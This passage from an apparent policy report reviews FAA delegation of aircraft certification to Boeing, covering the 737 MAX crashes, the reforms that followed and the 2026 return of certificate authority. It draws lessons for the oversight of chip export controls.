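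Congress wanted more delegation, partly because manufacturers complained about delays. An October 2018 law required the FAA to fully delegate the functions an approved company could perform, unless the agency had a safety or public interest reason not to. Later that month, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia.

### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

The crash killed 189 people, and another in Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 157. In both, a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Congress, the Transportation Department's Inspector General and an international panel of regulators investigated how the FAA had approved it.

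Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not know about the change or understand its importance. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test, and found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

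The FAA's Boeing office had a little over 40 people to oversee about 1,500 in Boeing's unit. In a 2016 internal survey of the unit, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Commercial pressure and a loss of government expertise made each other worse. Boeing was racing to catch up with a new Airbus and had promised airlines that their pilots would not need expensive simulator training. An engineer who raised a question about MCAS could delay the company's most important product. FAA staff who had not done the detailed safety assessment would have struggled to notice what Boeing's version left out. An agency that delegates its hardest technical work for long enough will also have trouble recruiting and keeping people who can do it.

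In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Most of the money was compensation for airlines and the crash victims' families. The fine was $243.6 million, about a sixth of the fine TD Bank later paid the Justice Department.

### What Congress and the FAA changed

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve new members of a company's unit and assign its own advisers to them. It must also review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating their approval. The Act made it unlawful for managers to interfere with the unit's work and protected employees who report safety problems.

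In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing and seven for the FAA (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024). A later letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee cites the panel, the Inspector General and the committee's own report on whistleblowers as evidence that members of Boeing's unit were still under undue pressure.

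The FAA also took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. This did not prevent the accident of January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts that held it in place. An inspector who looks over a finished aircraft is unlikely to find bolts missing behind a cabin wall.

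In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* concluded that those processes were not effective. Flying's *DOT Audit* reported that the FAA lacked a good system for overseeing individual Boeing factories.

### Giving the authority back

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue certificates again for some aircraft. Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, so the agency could compare the results. According to the FAA (2026), it found similar production quality over eight months whichever of them issued the certificates, and on 20 July 2026 it returned the job to Boeing for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

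Governments could use this method for compute. A packaging firm could certify chips one month, and BIS could test them the next. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and Boeing knew that the agency was watching, so a company may do worse once the comparison stops.

The FAA's best argument for delegation is that it frees its inspectors for more useful work. In *Boeing Airworthiness Certificates*, the agency said that partly returning certification to Boeing in 2025 would let more inspectors observe critical stages of assembly. The missing bolts support this argument, since an inspector on the assembly line is more likely to notice that bolts are missing than one who signs a certificate at the end.

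Boeing also had much to gain from the return of its authority. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes regaining regulators' trust as crucial to increasing production and deliveries. The Inspector General had urged the FAA to set measurable criteria before returning authority, and the FAA had agreed to set them by 30 September 2025. The FAA began returning authority that month, so it is unclear whether the criteria guided the decision.

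The agency remains short of staff in other areas. Yamat (2026) reports in *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires* that a February 2026 audit found the agency lacked the staff to oversee maintenance at United Airlines properly and sometimes relied on virtual inspections when it should have visited.

### Judging an employer's product

Boeing's authorised engineers judge their own employer's product. They can see almost everything about it, but their managers may not want to hear what they find. Nvidia can learn about its own chips more easily than about its customers, who may lie to it. An approved chip designer is the closest match to Boeing's engineers, because a foundry can use the designer's own datasheet to establish that a chip is not controlled.

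Aviation failures are also much harder to hide than chip smuggling. After a crash, investigators recover the wreckage and publish what they find, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type within days. A smuggled chip may go unnoticed for years, if anyone ever notices it, so Congress might not get clear evidence like that which led it to tighten delegation after the 737 MAX crashes.

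The FAA could resume issuing the final certificates itself because Boeing finishes only a few hundred aircraft a year, all at its own factories in the United States. BIS could similarly take over testing chips that pass through an American laboratory. It could not take over the daily checks on who rents the chips in a Malaysian data centre, because it would need the operator's records and the Malaysian government's consent.
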